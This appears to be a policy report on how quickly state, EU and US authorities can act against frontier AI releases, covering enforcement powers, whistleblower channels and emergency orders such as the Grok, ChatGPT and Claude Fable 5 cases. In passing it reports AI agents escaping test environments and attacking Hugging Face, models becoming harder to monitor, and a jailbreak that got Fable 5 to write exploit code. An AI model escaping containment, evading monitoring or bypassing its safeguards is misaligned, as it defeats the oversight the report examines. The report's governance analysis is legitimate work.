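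California acted even faster over Grok. From late December 2025, users of X, the social network in the same group as xAI, used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January 2026. On 16 January he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter and gave the company five days to show what steps it had taken. This first contact came two days after the investigation opened and about three weeks after the images began to spread.

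X announced new limits on 14 January, the day the investigation opened and two days before the letter. It said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. But in early February, Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok, even when they told it that the people pictured had not consented. It is hard to tell how much California influenced X's decision, because regulators in Europe and Asia were pressing the company at the same time. The European Commission opened its own case later in January.

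The pictures were public and anyone could recognise the harm, so Bonta's staff didn't need an insider or a technical expert. xAI could also restrict one feature without withdrawing a model. An attorney general who learned from an engineer that an unreleased model had failed a biology test could write a letter just as quickly, but would be much less sure of its claims.

Attorneys general have more influence when a company needs their agreement. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it, because a non-profit based in California and incorporated in Delaware controlled the company. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes their letter of 5 September, which asked OpenAI's board for better safety measures while they reviewed the plan. On 28 October, both agreed not to oppose the plan. One of Delaware's conditions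 was that the board's safety committee could require changes, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The agreement came 53 days after the letter, although the states had been examining the reorganisation for about a year. The delay hurt OpenAI more than the states, unlike in an ordinary investigation. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, so an insider who wanted one stopped would still have to convince the committee or persuade an attorney general to ask why it had not acted.

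### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets the attorney general sue a large developer that doesn't publish or follow its safety framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or misses the deadline for reporting a serious incident. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The act doesn't give the attorney general a specific power to stop a release. That may be one reason Bonta turned to the older Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a company to change its conduct.

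The act also forbids developers to punish or silence certain employees who take a warning to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Employees can sue over retaliation, and if the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for warnings. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of insiders' reports, which should give the first public count of them.

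This protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors, outside advisers and staff in other jobs. A product engineer could rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection under either statute.

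In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first public allegation of a violation. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against the model acting against its instructions, because the model had a "High" cybersecurity rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only when a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this.

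The attorney general's office did not comment on whether it was investigating the allegation and has announced no action over it. OpenAI has made five more frontier releases since then. Because the allegation concerned a published framework, it could be made without an insider, but an official would still have had to interpret the framework and judge whether OpenAI's tests of independence were good enough. An employee who had seen the tests could have helped judge them. IBTimes UK mentions no SB 53 claim in its account of California's November lawsuit.

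New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the attorney general cannot enforce it yet. Once it does, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later replaced that ban with requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so the act will give the attorney general no simple ground for stopping a launch.

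Illinois has a frontier law too, SB 315, but it isn't among the states known to have sued OpenAI.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's. Insiders in New York can rely instead on the state's general labour law, which protects people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. That law covers former employees and many individual contractors, so a contractor who tests frontier models in New York may be better protected than one who does the same work in California.

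## The European Commission: the AI Act's enforcement steps and the record under older digital laws

The European Commission sent its first formal questions to AI developers in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. By early December it had not opened formal proceedings against any of them. The Commission has not yet completed an AI Act case, but its cases under older digital and competition laws have mostly taken between one and four years. It has sometimes got companies to act within days by threatening a temporary order. In 2024, TikTok withdrew a rewards scheme two days after the Commission said it intended to suspend the scheme.

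### How the AI Office handles a tip

Warnings about general-purpose AI models go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for these models. The Office launched an online whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). A developer's employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it anonymously in any official EU language. Officials can ask the source follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who it is, which could save weeks compared with an unsigned letter.

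The Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen working days whether it can handle the case. It should describe its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The median interval between frontier releases is 56 days, so three months is longer than one interval and six months is longer than three.

These deadlines are for replying to the source. They don't require the Office to question the company by any date, and after three months it could truthfully reply that it was still looking into the matter.

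Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report AI Act breaches from retaliation. Pingen notes that confidentiality was the main safeguard before then. The directive works through member states' national laws, so it may do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco. AIWI, a support group for AI whistleblowers, says US insiders may qualify for SEC protection and advises insiders to consult a lawyer before making contact.

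Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission through a separate channel. They must give their names, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets no deadline for a reply. The developer can also get access to the file, according to PPC Land. A business that depends on the developer may therefore hesitate to complain, and it will usually see a fault only after the model is on sale.

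### From talks to an order

The Office usually starts with informal talks, called technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and says officials may use formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. The Office has held such talks since 2025, when developers' duties began but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

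If talks fail, the Office can send a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Access can be slow to arrange. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which tests the most important models, waited months for access because the United States briefly halted exports, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. An EU official said this could happen again.

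After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Act uses the word "request", but these measures are binding in practice because a developer that refuses can be fined.

The Act makes some orders slower than others. Article 93 lets the European Commission demand compliance with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is in Article 55, and the Commission can order new safeguards against that risk only where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If an insider reports that a model helps novices make weapons, officials therefore have a reason to start an evaluation, but they need its results before they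 can order safeguards. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without meeting this condition, though officials would be unlikely to do so with a leading developer's model because of one tip.

A developer can shorten the process by offering commitments. Christoph notes that the Commission can make these binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Both sides then avoid arguing over whether the developer broke the law.

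Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. Procedural rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the opening and closing of proceedings, written observations, access to the file and limitation periods. A limitation period stops the Commission from fining a company many years after an infringement, but it does little to speed up a case.

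| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Office confirms receipt of a tip | 7 working days |
| Office tells the source whether it can handle the case | 14 working days |
| Office reports back on follow-up | 3 months, exceptionally 6 |
| Developer notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk | 2 weeks after it knows the model meets, or will meet, the criteria |
| Developer asks the Commission to reconsider that classification | At the earliest 6 months after the Commission's decision |
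| Developer answers a request for information | Set in each request |
| Developer gives access for an evaluation | Set in each request |
| Developer comments before a binding decision | At least 10 working days, unless the matter is too urgent |
| Commission opens proceedings, orders a measure or imposes a fine | No deadline in the Act |

Almost every fixed time limit in the table gives someone time to reply or protects the developer's right to be heard. The two-week notification is the most useful for a warning before release. A developer can often tell from its training plans that a model will meet the criteria, so the Office may know about the model months before the public does. An insider who then writes to the Office doesn't have to explain which model they mean.

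Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and all later frontier models came out after the 2025 cutoff, so they don't get this extra time.

The Office has stronger powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. Since a July 2026 change in the law, it can inspect and seal premises and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, PPC Land reports. It can also interview people during an inspection, according to Mondaq. These powers could shorten the evidence stage considerably, since daily penalties give a company a reason to answer quickly.

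### Whether the Commission must wait for a release

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a developer is still testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, report doubts about how far the rules extend. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply them during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

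On that reading, the Commission could not act formally during much of the period before a model's release. If an engineer reported in March that a model had failed a biology test in a sealed environment, the AI Office might have to wait until the model's launch in April to act formally, however quickly it processed the report. In the meantime, it could still call the developer, or act on the fault if the developer's released models shared it.

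The Act arguably supports a wider reading, because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from development, as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research activities. If the Commission takes this position, the companies may well challenge it in court, which could leave the question open for years.

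### The first four months of enforcement

The table gives the known steps since the powers began.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the powers began |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin | 0 |
| 24 August | Office sends its first requests for information | 22 |
| 9 October | Commission names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients | 68 |
| 6 November | Office sends both companies further questions about incidents | 96 |
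| 24 November | Commission receives replies | 114 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are planned | 124 |

Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, gives the earlier date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely to be right because 29 August was a Saturday. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the AI Act allows fines for ignoring one about a general-purpose model.

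Some of the August requests asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. In others, officials used their formal powers against more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The Commission did not identify the recipients until 9 October, when its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

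Accounts differ on when the AI Office first asked about the attacks on Hugging Face and other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg's sources also say the questions came in October.

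Virkkunen gave a later date for the specific questions about incidents. She told reporters in Lisbon that these had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November, after the companies had answered the general ones, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The topics she had described in October match the August requests, so the October reports may have concerned those. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* also reports two requests to each company, which fits her account. It is the only source for the date of the replies.

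If she is right, the questions came 113 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Alabama took 34 to 46 days to send its subpoena about the same event, and the FTC took 90 days to send its demands. If the questions instead came in October, the Commission took at least 77 days. It sent general requests on 24 August, 39 days after the disclosure, but these went to many companies, and the start of the new powers probably prompted them more than the attack did.

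The companies seem to have replied within 18 days to the November questions about the summer's incidents. Anthropic released its next flagship, Fable 5.2, three days after the questions went out. OpenAI released its own, GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days after that, a week before officials received the answers.

The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that developers do report incidents, as they must under the EU's code of practice within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. But the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own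 agents were doing. An employee who works on monitoring could give the Commission some of the missing information faster than a formal request would, but whether anyone has done so has not been publicly reported.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would put the companies on notice but wouldn't require them to change a model.

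### How long older cases have taken

The closest precedent for enforcement of the AI Act is the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Christoph expected the AI Office's first actions to attract the same scrutiny as the early DSA cases. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms took effect in late August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, 115 days later. By 25 November 2026, 115 days after its own enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had not opened a formal case.

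| Company and subject | Law | Formal opening | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, verification marks, advertising archive and data access | DSA | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 718 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | DSA | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 (commitments) | 461 |
| Apple, app developers' links to outside offers | Digital Markets Act | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 394 |
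| Meta, payment or consent to tracking | Digital Markets Act | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 394 |
| Microsoft, sale of Teams with Office | Competition law | 27 July 2023 | 12 September 2025 (commitments) | 778 |
| Google, Android | Competition law | 15 April 2015 | 18 July 2018 | 1,190 |
| Meta, Marketplace | Competition law | 4 June 2021 | 14 November 2024 | 1,259 |
| Apple, music streaming | Competition law | 16 June 2020 | 4 March 2024 | 1,357 |
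| Google, advertising technology | Competition law | 22 June 2021 | 5 September 2025 | 1,536 |

The Commission took 718 days from formally opening the X case to reach a decision, about the same as the SEC's average time from opening a matter to its first action. It had sent X a request for information 67 days before the formal opening, in October 2023. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and took almost 17 more months to reach a decision, although the findings covered only three fairly simple points. Its investigation of illegal content and disinformation on X, opened on the same day as the case, was still unfinished at the time of the decision.

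In its decision, the Commission fined X €120 million, but the process continued. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about its verification marks and 90 to present a plan for its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. If the Commission opens an AI Act case in January 2027 and that case takes as long as X's, the decision will come around the end of 2028. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about thirteen frontier models in that time.

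The Commission opened another DSA case against X in January 2026, over the Grok images, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports. The case began on 26 January, about a month after the images began to spread and 12 days after California began its own investigation. On 8 January, the Commission had ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. That binding order came within about two weeks of the images' first spread, but it did not require changes to Grok. The Commission isn't publicly known to have made a final decision since.

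The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies' control over markets, sets the Commission a target of deciding within 12 months of opening proceedings whether a company has broken the rules. The Commission missed the target by 29 days in the Apple and Meta cases. It opened two cases against Google's parent, Alphabet, on the same day as those, and had reached only preliminary findings when the 12 months ended.

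The same law sets a stricter deadline of six months for the narrower task of specifying what a company must do to comply. The Commission used this procedure to tell Apple how to open its devices to rival products, and finished in 181 days, from September 2024 to March 2025. It didn't have to prove an infringement first, which probably explains much of the difference. This still took more than three times the median release interval.

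Competition cases are slower still. The five in the table lasted from a little over two years to more than four, counted from formal opening, which can come well after the first complaint. Spotify complained about Apple in March 2019, 15 months before the Commission opened the music streaming case. Competition cases involve long economic arguments about markets. An AI Act case would mostly avoid these, but the Commission has far less experience of judging technical evidence about models.

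The selection favours well-known companies that could afford to contest every point, but the leading AI developers are also such companies. ZDFheute reports that the whole procedure under the AI Act will usually take months or years, and that the Commission is not currently considering a ban on any model.

### Interim measures

All three older bodies of law let the Commission impose interim measures when waiting for a final decision could cause serious damage. The Commission must show that the company has probably broken the law, and the company normally gets a chance to respond first.

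In April 2024, TikTok released the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain, which rewarded users for watching videos. On 17 April the Commission gave the company 24 hours to produce its assessment of the risks. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, so the Commission did not have to order it. TikTok then promised to withdraw the scheme permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened the case.

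A frontier developer might react the same way if the Commission could threaten it with a temporary order. But TikTok gave up only a minor feature in two countries, and delaying a frontier model would be a far bigger loss for a developer.

The Commission has rarely used interim measures in competition cases. In October 2019, 112 days after opening a case against the chipmaker Broadcom, it ordered the company to stop applying certain terms in its contracts with customers. This was its first such order in 18 years.

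The Commission's WhatsApp case directly involves AI services, but it is a competition case. On 15 October 2025, Meta announced that from 15 January 2026 it would bar general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, from the service that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December. On 9 February 2026, it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures so that rivals could return. This notice, which was not yet an order, came 67 days after the investigation opened, 117 days after Meta's announcement and 25 days after the ban took effect. In early March, Meta offered to readmit rivals for twelve months, for a fee. In late December, Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the terms.

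The Commission took this long even though the evidence was a published contract clause and Meta had announced the start date three months ahead.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no provision for interim measures. The nearest equivalent is the Commission's power to restrict a model, which in urgent cases it can use without giving the developer the usual ten working days to comment. The Commission can still order interim measures under the DSA against platforms it has designated as very large. These could cover Grok as part of X, but not a model that a developer sells to businesses through an API.

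### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under the AI Act, a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office a formal alert, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Office can then evaluate the model without first finding that the developer's written answers are inadequate.

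An alert could save a good deal of time. The Office sent its first requests on 24 August and was still assessing replies on 4 December, 102 days later. With an alert, it could have asked for access to a model at the start. Most of the experts work outside government and follow the research closely, so they may also recognise a dangerous result sooner than a case handler would.

But an alert from the expert panel doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the panel needs evidence before it can write one. Developers don't routinely show the panel unreleased models, and whistleblowers' reports go to the AI Office, whose rules restrict who inside the Commission may read them. The panel met on 9 October to discuss the year's incidents, according to Punto Informatico. It is not publicly known to have issued an alert about OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer.

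### Staff, and the case for talking first

The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count, including people who promote the use of AI as well as those who enforce the law. The unit that oversees the most capable models is much smaller. Christoph cites a study by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The X case under the DSA took almost two years, although Christoph notes that the team enforcing that law was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

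The Office has to read the long safety report that comes with each frontier release, deal with dozens of other developers and with the companies that must give it summaries of their training data, and handle the new duties it received in July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher quoted by ZDFheute, says the responsible department needs many more people and more technical expertise.

This shortage is one reason to prefer talks. Officials can question a developer's safety team in a video call within days of receiving a tip, without drafting a legal document or deciding whether the Act covers a model in testing. They can ask for another test or a safeguard while the developer can still easily add it. Developers also have reasons to cooperate, because the Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that have signed its code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, and will send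 more requests for information to those that haven't. Mätzler, who dealt with the Office on behalf of developers during the first year, describes its approach as very cooperative.

The Commission has not published a list of the changes developers made after these talks, so outsiders cannot check the argument or tell whether the talks altered or delayed any release. The Office had been talking to developers for about a year when the summer's incidents occurred, but according to Virkkunen, it still read about some of them in the news.

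An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, Pour Demain and others, which Uuk summarises, calls on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Verification would slow each case unless the Office hired more people. An insider with access to the original test results could do some of that checking for the Office before the model went on sale.

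## Emergency orders that reached an AI product within days or weeks

Authorities in Italy, Ireland and the United States have restricted or delayed an AI product within two weeks of the event that prompted them. The US Commerce Department acted fastest. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5, one day after Amazon reported a weakness in the model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide that evening, three days after launching it.

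| Product and authority | Trigger | Act | Days between | Effect on the product | Later investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 20 March 2023, data leak | 30 March, urgent order | 10 | Offline in Italy for four weeks | Fine after 583 days, annulled in 2026 |
| Bard, Ireland | June 2023, notice of EU launch | 13 June, regulator objects publicly | Probably a few | EU launch about a month late | Inquiry into a related model from September 2024 |
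| Grok, Ireland | 26 July 2024, users notice a setting | 8 August, promise in court | 13 | X stops using some training data | Inquiry from April 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 20 January 2025, R1 model released | 30 January, urgent order | 10 | App unavailable in Italian stores | No final decision known |
| Claude Fable 5, United States | 11 June 2026, Amazon's report | 12 June, export-control letter | 1 | Offline worldwide for 18 days | Order withdrawn on 30 June |

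### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR lets national authorities temporarily limit or ban a company's use of personal data while they investigate.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case after reading about it in the press, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, objecting that ChatGPT gave some inaccurate information about people and that OpenAI didn't check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13. The order took effect immediately, and the Garante opened its investigation at the same time, the news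 agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked access from the country.

The president could act this fast because the Garante's urgent procedure lets him sign an order alone, though the order lapses unless the four-member board confirms it within a month, according to Il Foglio (2023). The board confirmed this one on 8 April. Three days later the authority offered to suspend it if OpenAI made a specified set of changes by 30 April, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form for refusing the use of their data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 39 days after the leak, which is well under the median release interval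 of 56 days.

The full investigation took much longer. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, 583 days after the urgent order, and told it to run a public awareness campaign. Between the order and the fine, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, and the Garante later removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the urgent order.

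According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the judge annulled the Garante's decision on a single point of jurisdiction, without considering whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The point was apparently the GDPR's rule that the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when the Garante issued its urgent order in 2023, so any national authority could step in. OpenAI established one in Dublin in February 2024, 322 days after the order. If this was the reason, the Garante lost its case partly because it was still investigating when OpenAI opened the Dublin office.

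The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The chatbot was downloaded millions of times within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). On 28 January the authority asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January, two days after first contacting them, the Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

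The Garante's order against DeepSeek had less effect than its order against OpenAI. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, but people who had installed it could reportedly keep using it. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so the order couldn't stop people from running the model themselves. The Garante isn't publicly known to have reached a final decision.

### Ireland, Grok and Bard

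Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU data protection regulator for X and Google because both have their main EU offices in Dublin. It has acted quickly twice, both times without issuing an order of its own.

X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. On 26 July users noticed a setting, switched on by default, that allowed this. In early August the Irish regulator asked the High Court to suspend the processing, using for the first time a section of Irish law for urgent cases. According to Irish press accounts, the case was urgent partly because a new version of Grok was due that month. On 8 August X promised the court that it would stop using the posts it had collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator ended the court case on 4 September, after X made the promise permanent.

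X gave this promise 13 days after users noticed the setting and 93 days after it started using the posts. The promise had little effect on the product. It didn't require xAI to retrain any model, and xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the hearing. The regulator opened a full inquiry into the training in April 2025 and had not reached a decision by February 2026, when it opened another inquiry into Grok's sexualised images.

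Bard, Google's first public chatbot, is the better example of a regulator changing a launch. Google released it in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and told the Irish regulator in June that it would launch in the EU that week. On 13 June the regulator said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis that the GDPR requires before a company starts risky processing of personal data. Google postponed the launch, and Bard reached the EU on 13 July with clearer information for users and more control over their data. Google also agreed to send the regulator a report after three months.

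The regulator hadn't investigated anything when Bard was delayed. It only had to say that a required assessment was missing, not prove that Bard was harmful. The delay lasted about a month, which Google could use to write the assessment. In September 2024 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether Google had done the assessment properly for PaLM 2, a language model that had powered Bard.

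A year after the Bard delay, the Irish regulator also got Meta to pause a plan to train its models on Europeans' posts. Meta had intended to start on 26 June 2024. Privacy campaigners complained to 11 national authorities on 6 June, and Meta agreed to the pause on 14 June. The plan was public because Meta had to notify its users.

### Why the US government suspended Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government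 several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that other developers' models worried him too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

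On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says they gave it a 90-minute deadline at 1 p.m. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to David Sacks, a White House adviser quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other companies' models could produce the same results.

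At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including foreign nationals living in the United States and its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

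Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company that it needs an export licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had previously used such letters mainly to stop sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed Lutnick's letter and that none had to.

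### What evidence officials had

Officials and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code.

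Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, which the public hasn't seen, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in her assessment.

Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests after learning of the problem. Any tests prompted by Amazon's report must have been brief, because officials demanded the model's withdrawal within a day of Jassy's call. But federal testers already knew the model, because Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to attack Fable's safeguards.

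Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, and some officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. The single day between Amazon's report and the order therefore probably understates how long the government had been considering an order.

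### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend to show that it had already fixed the problem, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had said the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

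On 26 June, 14 days after the order, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because officials knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

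Fable 5 was offline for 18 of the 45 days between its launch and Anthropic's next frontier release. It returned with stricter safeguards because of the government's intervention, but it had been on sale for three days before it went offline.

The episode also seems to have affected an unreleased model. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm doesn't name the developer, but it was evidently OpenAI, because Axios reported a week later that GPT-5.6 was on hold. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. The request might have come anyway, because an executive order of 2 June had already invited developers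 to share models before release, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

### What made fast action possible

| Case | Evidence | Legal basis in place | Already on sale | Insider known to be the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Public | Yes | Yes | No |
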